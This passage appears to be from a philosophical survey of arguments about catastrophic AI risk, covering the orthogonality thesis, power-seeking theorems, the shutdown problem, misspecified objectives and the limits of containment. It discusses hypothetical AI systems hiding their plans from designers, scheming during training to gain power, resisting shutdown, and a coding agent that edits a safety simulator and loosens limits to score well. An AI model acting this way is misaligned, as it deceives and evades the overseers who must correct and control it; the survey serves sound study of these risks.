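Even if a superintelligence discovered the moral truth and acted on it, people would be safe only if that truth required their survival. One candidate for the truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that the right act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* which says that, if this theory were correct, the machine would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains produce far less pleasure per kilogram than hedonium would, so the machine would turn our atoms into hedonium too.

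Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the machine would convert almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium but leave the Milky Way for humans and other animals. The machine would still have about a hundred billion galaxies to convert. A machine that cared only about maximising pleasure would have no reason to accept the compromise unless its designers had built it in.

Müller and Cannon say that if human extinction were ethically best, it would be odd to call it a risk. Dung thinks we probably ought not to resist it then. They may be right about what people should do, but an upper bound on the probability of extinction must cover every case of extinction, including any that would be ethically best.

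The moral argument does give an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe, but a very loose one. Suppose a reader takes the most generous figure from the survey and gives realism and internalism a 41 percent chance of both being true. Even if she is certain of the rest of the argument, the upper bound is 59 percent. Suppose she instead gives a 70 percent chance to each of three further claims, assuming the earlier ones hold: that the machine would discover the moral truth, that its moral motives would outweigh its others, and that the moral truth favours human survival. The whole argument then has a 14 percent chance of being sound, which raises the upper bound to 86 percent. This bound applies only to catastrophes that a superintelligence would cause for its own reasons.

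### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom answers the moral argument with the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom says "more or less" to allow for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, for example because it would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was.

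The thesis is easiest to see in the standard model of rational choice. An agent considers the possible outcomes o of each action a and chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

where P(o|a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. An agent can become more intelligent by estimating the probabilities better or by considering more actions, and neither changes U. If an engineer replaced U with −U, the agent would use the same skill to bring about the outcomes it had previously avoided. Armstrong notes that the thesis is trivially true of a machine built like this. Neural networks and people, however, don't contain a separate U that an engineer could replace.

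To cover other designs, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Engineers could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. That AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each option, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. A critic of the thesis would have to say that nobody can build such an oracle, even though a superintelligence needs the same predictive skill to make its own plans.

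The critic might reply that a morally good oracle would refuse to help or would lie. Armstrong suggests having a large committee of human-level AIs check what the superintelligence does, but accepts that this wouldn't work if the superintelligence could trick any such committee. His argument is therefore more convincing for machines somewhat above human level than for those vastly above it.

The thesis resembles the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because a machine might have other desires strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs. He also argues that a machine could be intelligent without being rational in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, a preference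 Parfit thought irrational. The man could still be brilliant at planning, including at scheduling painful events for Tuesdays.

### Would a machine keep a bad goal?

A superintelligence that started with a bad goal might keep it even after reconsidering it. Häggström gives the example of a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. It would make fewer if it switched, so it doesn't switch.

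There are exceptions, such as a case Häggström imagines in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip it finds. If the machine agrees to care about ecosystems, its captor will preserve a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The machine accepts because that is the way to get the most paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, and the weak version is only that each such combination can exist in some environment. The captured machine is a counterexample to the strong version only.

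Häggström admits that his main argument is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like making paperclips, which people who think moral truth would change that goal deny. People also change their goals after reflection, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't give up. This isn't fully convincing, since hunger strikers override the drive for food for something they value more.

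The more serious challenges to the thesis are about how minds develop. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is inherently tied to values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of animals, but it shows only that intelligence develops alongside some values, which can still be harmful to others, as a tiger's are to deer.

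Dung argues that critics need to show that some abilities require particular goals. The philosopher Peter Railton comes close to this. He suggests that people learn to respond to moral considerations together with other features of the world, so a mind that couldn't respond to moral considerations would be worse at responding to the rest. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If the same is true of machines, a superintelligence without moral sensitivity might be possible but hard to build.

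The evidence from machines so far suggests otherwise. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, can produce great skill at maximising almost any reward, including a meaningless one such as points in a video game. But Dung accepts that nobody knows whether such varied rewards could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

### Possible goals and likely goals

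The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't infer from it how often harmful goals will occur. Bostrom also says that a goal like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often move from the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about possibility, to much stronger claims, such as that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. In a poll by its author, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between the two. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples were tiny and some respondents may have misread the options, but the confusion is understandable because statisticians often use "orthogonal"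 to mean "uncorrelated".

Intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated even if every combination of them is possible. Most developers want their machines to be compatible with human life, and if that is about as easy to achieve as anything else, most machines will be. The thesis therefore sets no lower bound above zero on the probability of harmful goals, but it does refute any claimed proof that superintelligence must be safe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it in this limited way, to show that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare.

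### Does the case for danger equivocate?

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for one kind of intelligence but argue that the case for danger also relies on another. They reconstruct the case roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

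The argument is valid only if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding the means to a given goal. They accept that general superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goals. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises.

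They consider two ways to repair the argument. They think the second premise is false if both premises are about general intelligence, because a person brought up to count sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt the first premise. A program that only searches for good moves in the board game Go is superhuman at its task and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They argue that a machine capable of this could also ask whether winning at Go matters.

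Müller and Cannon illustrate this with thoughts that an imaginary Go machine might have. People who fear such machines suppose it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. Yet they seem to assume it could never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

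The usual reply is that the machine can have all these thoughts without being motivated by them. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from accepting it. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence leads it to say no. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the machine will deny that killing people is bad in itself. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", it can agree that killing is bad and carry on anyway. If "bad" means "objectively wrong", Müller and Cannon need the claim that moral knowledge motivates every intelligent agent, and that claim has its difficulties.

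Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders might say instead that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for reflection to discover. They argue that defenders who said this couldn't even discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man. He says he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily, though he is highly sceptical of moral realism.

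Human history is also a problem for Müller and Cannon. Bales and colleagues point out that people with general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that was supposed to stop them. Reflection can also lead to different conclusions. One parent playing chess with a young child might decide that the point is for both to enjoy it and let the child win, while another might decide that children need to learn how to lose. Häggström considers the possibility that reflection would lead most machines to one of a few stable goals, in which case designers would have to start a machine with goals close enough to a good one. A machine might also begin to reflect only after it had caused harm.

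Someone who argues that AI is dangerous can also avoid the equivocation by making weaker claims. The premises could be that people may build a generally intelligent machine and might lose control of it, and that such a machine might have goals that conflict with human survival, even if it can reflect on them. Both premises are then about general intelligence, and together they support the conclusion that there is a risk. Müller and Cannon would dispute the second premise, but to refute it they would have to show that reflection reliably leads to harmless goals.

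Even if Müller and Cannon are right about the original argument, their objection alone sets no upper bound on the risk. They would have to add that any machine able to escape human control would revise its harmful goals before acting on them. A reader who gives that claim a 20 percent chance of being true would get an upper bound of 80 percent on the risk from such machines. Müller and Cannon themselves say that very capable instrumental AI could cause great damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, and that they may have made a mistake.

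### Would a superintelligence understand what we meant?

In one of many stories about AI granting wishes in ways nobody wanted, people ask a superintelligence to make humans happy, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued in a 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, that such a machine is incoherent. It would know what people mean by happiness and that programmers make mistakes, yet it would treat its own plan as beyond question. He thought a machine that ignored so much evidence against its plan would make similar mistakes about everything else, and so would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

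Loosemore is right that a superintelligence wouldn't misunderstand a simple request, and language models have made this point more convincing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues against simply assuming that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or human instructions. It cites research showing that language models consistently understand moral questions well, and argues that this makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

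But knowing what someone intended is different from being moved by it. People who know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction still use contraception, and nobody thinks they have misunderstood evolution. Suppose that training accidentally gave a machine the goal of raising dopamine levels. It could know that its designers had wanted something else. They would consider its goal a mistake, but the machine would count something as a mistake only if it led to less dopamine. Because it understood people, it would also know that they would object, which would be a reason to hide its plan.

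*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI models on decisions from science fiction, claims that machines naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, and that this makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. It takes the orthogonality thesis to imply that a superintelligence could lack common sense. But Bostrom's paperclip maker could have excellent common sense and use it to make paperclips. Good answers to test questions are evidence that a model knows what people consider sensible, but weaker evidence of how it would use real power. Developers also train commercial language models on human feedback, so the models' good behaviour may not come from intelligence alone.

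Loosemore's argument works much better for a machine whose final goal is to do what people intend. Such a machine would treat evidence about their intentions as evidence about its own goal, so understanding them better would help it serve them better. Designers could try to build one, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that learn what people want instead of starting with a fixed goal. The upper bound on the risk then depends on whether the designers succeed, and Loosemore's point about incoherence can't settle that. A reader who is 70 percent confident that every powerful machine will have such a goal can put the risk that machines will defy their users' intentions at no more than 30 percent. She would still have to add the risk from users who intend harm.

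## Do arguments about goals show that power-seeking is likely?

Some theorists argue that people can predict part of a powerful machine's behaviour without knowing its goals, because a few means are useful for almost any goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, because it can't win games while switched off, and would try to get more computing power, unless its designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as instrumental convergence. His list of useful means includes staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, thinking better, and acquiring technology and resources. Later writers often group these together as forms of power, the ability to influence what happens.

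Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of the idea. The first is that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The case for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them.

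Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim about usefulness requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, we have to say more likely than what. Saving £1,000 makes someone more likely to afford a house than spending it would, but perhaps less likely than investing it would.

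Philosophers also dispute particular items on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it hasn't failed in this way. This argument is convincing when a goal fades unnoticed, but less so when a machine sees engineers coming to change its goal, because the machine still has the old goal when it decides whether to stop them.

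### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and four colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small decision tree shows how their reasoning works. A machine has two possible first moves:

- It can switch off, which leads to a single outcome, Off.
- It can stay on, which lets it choose between three outcomes, A, B and C.

Suppose the machine values Off at 4, C at 3, B at 2 and A at 1. Its best move is to switch off. But if we swap the value of Off with that of any other outcome, its best move is to stay on.

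| Values | Off | A | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Switch off |
| Off and A swapped | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| Off and B swapped | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Stay on |
| Off and C swapped | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Stay on |

There are 24 ways to assign the four values, and staying on is best in 18 of them, or 75 percent.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version for machines that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. Suppose one move leads to a set of possible futures that includes a copy, with the states relabelled, of every future another move leads to. Suppose also that the machine can reach each set of futures only through the move that leads to it. Then, whatever probabilities we assign to the machine's possible rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the move with more options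 as favour the other.

They define the power of a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the most reward the machine can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and E is an average over the rewards it might have. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Power in this sense is roughly how well the machine could do from that state, averaged over many possible goals. In the small tree, if the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, switching off is worth 0.5 on average and staying on is worth 0.75.

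Turner and colleagues conjectured that machines which care about the distant future would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't support this conjecture. An agent has power in their sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and someone who only wanted to save the whales would seek that too. The result about shutdown might explain why people would find it hard to stop a machine that was already causing a catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why the machine would cause one.

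Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the Off state with "Dreamland", a network of states that a machine can enter but never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and A, B and C remain, the best of the twelve outcomes lies in Dreamland in 75 percent of random rankings. If this reasoning predicts behaviour, designers can make machines safe by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated machine would instead regard the nine states as much the same, we can infer little from the number of states about what it will do, either here or in the original tree.

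A defender could plausibly answer that the options open to a machine that stays on differ more than nine ways of counting sheep do. But the prediction then depends on which differences matter to the machine's goals, and the theorem was supposed to let us make the prediction without knowing that.

Thorstad's last objection is that the theorem shows how many shuffled reward functions favour staying on, but not how likely training is to produce them. By analogy, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two actions produces a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffled versions of him that prefer a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

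### What randomly chosen goals predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and giving itself more options later, but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concludes that these three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

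Random desires can produce a preference for certainty. For example, a machine might choose between outcome A for certain, an even chance of B or C, and an even chance of D or E. The value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A gamble's value is the average of two outcomes' values, so it is less often very high or very low than the value of A. The machine takes the best option, which is A about 38 percent of the time and each gamble about 31 percent of the time. Gallow calls this a bias because 38 percent is more than one in three, though the machine will still probably choose a gamble.

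It is unclear whether the biases favour seeking power. Gallow observes that gaining power creates more choices, and so more possible plans that begin this way. But such plans also leave more to chance. It is just as unclear whether the biases favour removing people. Removing unpredictable humans might leave less to chance, but Gallow argues that it could also close off options, since the machine would have fewer agents to interact with.

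Gallow's result also depends on the assumption that we can't infer how much the machine likes some possible worlds from how much it likes others. Most familiar goals have more structure. A machine that wants paperclips likes a world with a million of them and likes a similar world with two million even more, so extra steel is useful to it. The desires Gallow studies lack the structure that makes resources useful. They are scattered at random over possible worlds, so the machine would like worlds with more steel no better on average.

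Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* replies to Gallow and to an early version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, and tries to state that claim with fewer assumptions than Turner and colleagues made. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that no assignment of utilities to outcomes is ruled out, and that shuffling the utilities among the outcomes gives an equally likely assignment.

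From this, Tarsney proves that if one choice leaves open everything a second choice would, and more, a random agent is more likely to make the first. If the first choice extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will make it with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk or sacrifice to do so. Survival is a natural example, since an agent that survives can usually get the results of its own destruction by doing nothing.

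In most real choices, though, each option closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that nobody can rank every pair of options by power in a way that predicts what random agents will tend to choose. In the four-outcome version of his example, an agent can have a veto or a boost. The veto lets it eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

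| Agent | Expected utility of veto | Expected utility of boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto and the hard-to-please agent prefers the boost, so we need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which kind of power it will want.

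This matters less if the agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Almost any agent would be tempted to seek that power, unless it already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about a machine that could dominate the world than about one of many rivals, none of which has a realistic chance of anything like total control.

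Power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone else's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and each would accept whatever any of the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney also leaves open whether real machines' goals will be anything like random, and whether designers will make them averse to power.

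### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

An obvious objection to fears about AI is that people could switch off a dangerous machine. The usual reply is that the machine would resist because survival is useful for most goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this reply needs two further premises.

An agent usually has many goals, so whether survival is useful to it depends on all of them and on how much it cares about each. A machine that wants to make scientific discoveries and also to respect people's wishes may let them switch it off, even though this ends its research. The argument must also cover the case that matters, where the machine will cause an existential catastrophe unless it stops. Such a catastrophe would badly damage many goals, including any that depend on people being alive and well. So the argument has to assume that the machine cares little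 about human welfare, or cares much more about something else. That may be true of some machines, but it doesn't follow from the usefulness of survival.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better if it stays on will try to stop people from pressing its off button. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. A request can change what an agent prefers. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that something is badly wrong, which gives an agent that cares about the result a new reason to stop.

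Thornley's conditions exclude agents with an intrinsic aversion to tampering with the shutdown button. He argues that this aversion would be hard to train into a machine. Thorstad replies that it needs to be trained separately only if the machine would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe after people had begged it to stop, and this is the claim that needs support.

### Can a slightly wrong objective guarantee catastrophe?

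A machine might cause a catastrophe because its designers described their wishes imperfectly, regardless of what most possible goals would favour. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under specified conditions, a sufficiently capable machine would cause such a catastrophe. They study "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes without regard to how the machine produced them.

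In one example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for preventing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator, so it scores well on both measures while the risk of an enormous blackout grows. The company could forbid this trick once it knew about it, but there may be too many such tricks to list in advance.

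Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of uninformed machine. A robot that moves at random soon falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit it, and the result could be terrible for people. Performance is catastrophic, in their sense, if its expected value to the designer falls below some threshold V between those two levels. They prove that an objective can avoid this only if it contains at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants, where

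D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

and q is slightly above the expected value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. The quantity p is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, and the designer doesn't know which, the designer has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes to expect one of them to be achievable.

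The size of this requirement depends on numbers nobody knows. If V is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, D is about 2.3. The objective then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is smaller than many film files. Marklund and colleagues expect the true figure to be prohibitive, because an outcome in their example is a whole future history of requests, data and software logs, and identifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

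The theorem also assumes that the machine can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Learning that a blackout in Leeds is bad, for example, would not help it judge a blackout in York. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. A machine that learns the value of one outcome then knows the value of every outcome in its group, but learns nothing about other groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous. But people and language models generalise far more widely than this, and Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

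Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance, and that the machine knows its environment and pursues the objective as effectively as possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that a machine that optimises less hard can do better than one that acts at random, even with a very crude objective. They also suggest that designers could keep correcting the objective as they watch the machine work. They claim that their results cover any objective the AI industry now produces, but they acknowledge that developers usually stop training a system before release, and that such a system isn't explicitly optimising an objective once it is in use. It might still behave as if it were, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

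### Counting possible minds

Many arguments about AI goals share a form, which *counting arguments in ai safety* describes roughly as follows: many more of the possibilities are Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In the alarming version, X is a goal that would lead a machine to kill everyone, and Y is a goal compatible with human survival.

Carlsmith examined an argument of this kind in a 2023 report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming will do well in training only if it has one of a fairly narrow set of goals, such as completing the tasks it gets. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, because pretending to be good would help it achieve nearly any such goal. So there are more possible schemers than possible non-schemers that do well in training. In the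 strict version, the conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer. In a looser version, it is only that people should take the possibility seriously, because so many goals would lead to scheming.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise, or do well on examples they haven't seen. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using 80 labelled photographs, and we test it on 20 new ones. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label the new photographs, and only one is completely right. If every way were equally likely, the network would do no better than a coin toss. Real networks often do much better, so something must be wrong with the argument.

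One reply is that we should count the settings of the network's adjustable parameters instead of the ways it could label photographs. Take a simple program that measures the length of an animal's snout and answers "dog" whenever it exceeds some number t. If a single cut-off separates dogs from cats, almost any t that gets the 80 training photographs right will also get nearly all the new ones right. Counting values of t therefore correctly predicts that the program will succeed on new photographs, although counting labels predicts that it will fail. So a counting argument can work if it counts the right things. But defenders of the argument for scheming would then have to show that schemers take up more of the parameter settings that training is likely to reach, and nobody knows how to calculate that for a large AI system.

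Another reply is that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years learning how to make them do so, and no one has spent years learning how to prevent scheming. Memorisation is also easier to notice than scheming, because a network that has memorised its training examples fails when researchers test it on new ones, whereas a competent schemer would pass the test.

Experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues show why neither side can rely on counting alone. They trained a program to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin, always placed at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Training hadn't distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching the end, and the program learned the wrong goal. But it didn't learn any of the countless bizarre behaviours that would also have fitted its training. Placing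 the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these arguments with the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than assembling each one at random. The proteins people use to see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so a small change to one can produce something close to the other. Developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people produced, and they can study each system before building the next. This is a good reason to reject estimates based only on the number of possible minds, but it doesn't show that development will produce safe systems. Gyges agrees that careless developers could cause a disaster.

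### The cube factory

Counting arguments usually rely on the principle of indifference to treat the possibilities as equally likely. An example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows what can go wrong. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long, and we know nothing else about it. If every length is equally likely, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having sides shorter than half a metre.

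But we could describe the same cubes by volume, which lies between 0 and 1 cubic metre. A cube with a half-metre side has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so if every volume is equally likely, the chance of a side shorter than half a metre is 1/8. If every face area is equally likely instead, the chance is 1/4. Our ignorance is the same in each case, so the principle gives three incompatible answers.

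Under the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely, the probability of scheming depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we treat every possible long-term goal as equally likely, nearly all AIs that do well in training are schemers. If we instead divide AIs into those that want what their designers want, those that want high scores and those that are scheming, the probability of scheming is one third. To get a definite answer, we need a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each set of goals receives.

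In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar used one such rule to argue that AIs may avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. As Thorstad explains, they assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. He asks readers to imagine finding someone's pet albino snake unattended. They have never been in this situation, but they have learned enough about theft and snakes to walk away. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent trained not to steal ordinary snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino ones. Thorstad points out that current systems don't behave like that.

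### What would justify a measure over goals?

We can trust equal probabilities for a roulette wheel because a tiny difference in the speed of the spin changes the number that comes up. Almost any ordinary way of spinning the wheel therefore gives each number about the same chance. Giving equal probability to an AI's possible goals would require a similar fact about training. Researchers could look for one by training many systems in slightly different ways and recording the goals they acquire. This would work only if researchers could detect those goals, including any that a system was hiding, and if the results also held for much more capable systems.

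Another approach is to look for conclusions that hold under many measures. In the cube example, the chance of a side longer than half a metre is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over lengths, 3/4 over areas and 7/8 over volumes. Anyone who accepts that one of these three measures is right can conclude that the chance is at least 1/2 without knowing which. (Someone could still propose a fourth measure that gives a lower figure.)

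Tarsney's theorems are robust in this way, because they hold for every distribution that treats outcomes symmetrically. But symmetry is a strong assumption about a system that people have trained. It implies that, before we look at the details, the system is no more likely to place a high value on human survival than to place an equally high value on human extinction. Gallow assumes random desires, which raises the same problem, and asks critics which probability distribution they would use instead. The question is fair, and nobody has a well-supported answer.

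### How likely are power-seeking and catastrophe?

The theorems show at most that, under certain conditions, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power. To estimate how likely a real machine is to seek power, we need to know how likely it is to have goals that favor that option. The probability of catastrophe also depends on how much power the machine would seek, what it would do to people to get it, and whether it would succeed. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states seek power without destroying all their rivals, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might similarly want power, but not enough to wipe out humanity for it.

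Suppose a reader thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that a very capable machine will have both goals no better than random and an easy opportunity to gain near-absolute power. If Tarsney's conditions hold, such a machine is more likely than not to take it, so the probability that it seeks power is at least 5 percent. She also thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that a machine seeking this much power would be willing to disempower humanity permanently, and at least a 50 percent chance that it would then succeed. Her lower bound on the probability of catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1 percent.

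Only one step in this calculation, from random goals to seeking power, comes from a theorem. A reader who thinks that training almost always gives machines tolerable goals might put the first figure at 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent. With the same theorem and later estimates, the lower bound would then be 0.01 percent.

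## Can it be proved that advanced AI cannot be made safe?

Several authors claim to prove that nobody can ever guarantee that a powerful machine is safe. If they are right, building one may seem likely to end in disaster. Most of these proofs rely on a result from the 1930s about what one program can work out about others.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop. It is harder to tell whether a program will finish if it tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops only when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

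Alan Turing's 1936 proof, which Landgrebe and Smith cite as an example of mathematical impossibility, shows that no program can tell in every case whether a program will stop. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Suppose there is such a program, H. Given any program and any input, H correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write a second program, C. Given the text of a program P, C runs H to find out what P would do with its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", C runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", C stops.
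3. Now give C its own text. If H outputs "stops", C runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", C stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable, meaning no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. Particular cases can still be easy, such as the program that counts to ten.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it correctly identifies prime numbers. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which anyone can check.

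### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these ideas to AI. They imagined a procedure that could tell whether any given program, with any given input, would harm people, and they proved that it can't exist:

1. Take any program T and input I. Running T in isolation harms nobody.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
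3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. A procedure that recognised every harmful program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world. To contain it, people would need to block its harmful actions and allow the rest. They concluded that no single algorithm can do this in every case.

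That is much weaker than the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The claim also became more modest over time. An early version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called containment impossible, whereas the published paper calls "total containment" impossible. It adds that, at best, people would have to accept a small rate of error in judging which machines are harmful. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, but even he observed in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

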